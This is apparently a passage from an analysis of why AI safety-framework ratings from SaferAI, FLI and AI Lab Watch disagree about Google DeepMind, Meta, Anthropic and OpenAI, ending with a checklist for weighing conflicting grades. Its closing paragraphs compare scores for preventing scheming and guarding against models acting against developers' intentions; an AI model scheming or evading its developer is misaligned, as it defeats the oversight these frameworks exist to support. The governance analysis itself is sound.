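The ratings may also disagree because SaferAI scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, while FLI's July 2026 reviewers saw version 3.1. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. SaferAI had marked Google DeepMind down for relying almost entirely on a single level. If the new tier raised Google DeepMind's score on that criterion from 25% to 50%, its total would rise by about half a point, closing most of Meta's lead.

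The reviewers also had something to criticise in Meta's newer framework, which contains numerical test thresholds for some cyberattack risks but discloses none for chemical and biological risks. But new versions can't be the original cause of the disagreement, because FLI already had Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall in December 2025, when its reviewers read the same versions of both frameworks as SaferAI's scorers.

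The strictness of the raters' standards probably matters least here. A strict standard lowers both developers' scores without by itself favouring either one. But it can make their ranking less reliable, because both end up near the bottom of the scale, where one changed score can reverse their order.

These checks suggest that Google DeepMind does more safety work than Meta and that their frameworks are about equally strong, but they don't show which developer is better prepared for a safeguard to fail. On the eight criteria, Meta scores 22% and Google DeepMind 17%, mainly because Meta scored 50% for its commitment to stop and Google DeepMind only 10%. FLI's reviewers now find that both companies have weakened their pause commitments. If Meta's current commitment also scored 10%, its overall score would fall to about 16%, just below Google DeepMind's.

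### Why Anthropic's grade rose after its retreat

FLI raised Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and FLI strongly criticises that change in the later edition. In this case, FLI's grade disagrees with its own written findings.

The kind of evidence probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings, because the domain covered published frameworks both times. But the documents had changed a great deal. In December, the reviewers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In July, they had version 3.2 and a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

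FLI's reviewers praise Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and for letting third parties check its compliance. These two strengths can't explain the rise, because both were already in version 2.2 and SaferAI had given each 75%.

Other strengths are new. Anthropic now promises risk reports every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model, and the reviewers credit it for having outsiders review the reports. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the current Responsible Scaling Policy sets no thresholds. A reviewer could reasonably think these additions outweigh the lost promise, especially if they never expected Anthropic to keep it.

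SaferAI's weights show how such a trade could work. Suppose the wider coverage raised Anthropic's score for covering known risks from 50% to 75%. That criterion is worth 5% of the total, so the company would gain 1.25 points. It would lose 1.6 points if it no longer got any credit for its commitment to stop. Listing two more risks could therefore make up for most of the points lost by dropping that commitment, even in a rating with fixed and published weights.

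FLI's grading sheets also record a weakness that the higher grade does not show. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its own commitments are less ambitious. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's main justification, which is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. A reviewer who accepts that argument would deduct less for the change than one who rejects it.

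Anthropic's account of the new version cites successes of the old one. The company applied stronger safeguards to relevant models in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. These successes may have improved reviewers' opinion of the company, but they came from commitments in earlier versions, so they are not a good reason to give the new text a higher grade.

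The reviewers' discretion could explain the rise even without the new documents. FLI attributes the harshest comment about Anthropic's retreat to one reviewer, and the others may have been more favourable. The panel also gained a member, Robert Trager, who specialises in the international governance of technology. If six reviewers left their grades for Anthropic unchanged, with an average of 2.6 (a C+), and a seventh gave it a B+ (3.3), the average would rise to 2.7, a B-. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so one person's influence could be even greater.

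The size of the rise is also unknown, because FLI publishes only letter grades for each domain. Anthropic's average might have risen by 0.01 or by more than half a grade point.

A shift in the standard is the hardest cause of disagreement to test. FLI's grading scale is fixed, so a developer that weakens its commitments should get a lower grade even if the whole industry does the same. But a reviewer who sees OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weaken similar commitments may come to regard Anthropic's framework as good by comparison.

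The legal texts in the July sheets may have had a similar effect. FLI added laws from three US states to the EU rules it already quoted. The state laws define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's compliance framework uses very similar figures. FLI told reviewers that the laws were only context, but a document written to satisfy a law will naturally look good when reviewers compare the two.

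The new documents and the reviewers' discretion are the most plausible causes, but FLI's published grades are too broad to separate them. The reviewers' comments and the wording of the policy both show a weaker commitment than before to stopping when safeguards fail. They are much better evidence on this question than the higher grade, which does not show that Anthropic is now more likely to stop.

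### What to do with two conflicting grades

1. Write down what each grade covers, and compare the parts that match. SaferAI's total should be compared with FLI's Safety Frameworks grade before FLI's overall grade.
2. Find the version of the framework behind each grade. If the versions differ, look for changes in the passages that matter to you.
3. Check whether the gap is large enough to explain. One point from SaferAI or one letter step from FLI may reflect a single judgement.
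4. Look up the criteria that bear on your question. If the rater publishes its weights, recalculate the total and see whether the order survives when you leave out any one criterion.
5. Read the written reasons, then the passage of the framework they refer to. Give more weight to a reason you can confirm than to a grade without one.
6. Look for tests or incidents that show what the developer does in practice.

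SaferAI rates OpenAI above Google DeepMind, 33% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch rates Google DeepMind above OpenAI, 21% to 17%. OpenAI leads in all four of SaferAI's dimensions, so changing the dimensions' weights could not reverse that order. In AI Lab Watch, most of Google DeepMind's lead comes from safety research, which accounts for 2.7 of about 3.6 points.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about models that act against their developer's intentions. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 8% and OpenAI 2% for preventing scheming. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 22% and OpenAI 30% for their frameworks' protections against misaligned behaviour. The two raters rank the companies in opposite order, but both score them as poorly prepared for such models.
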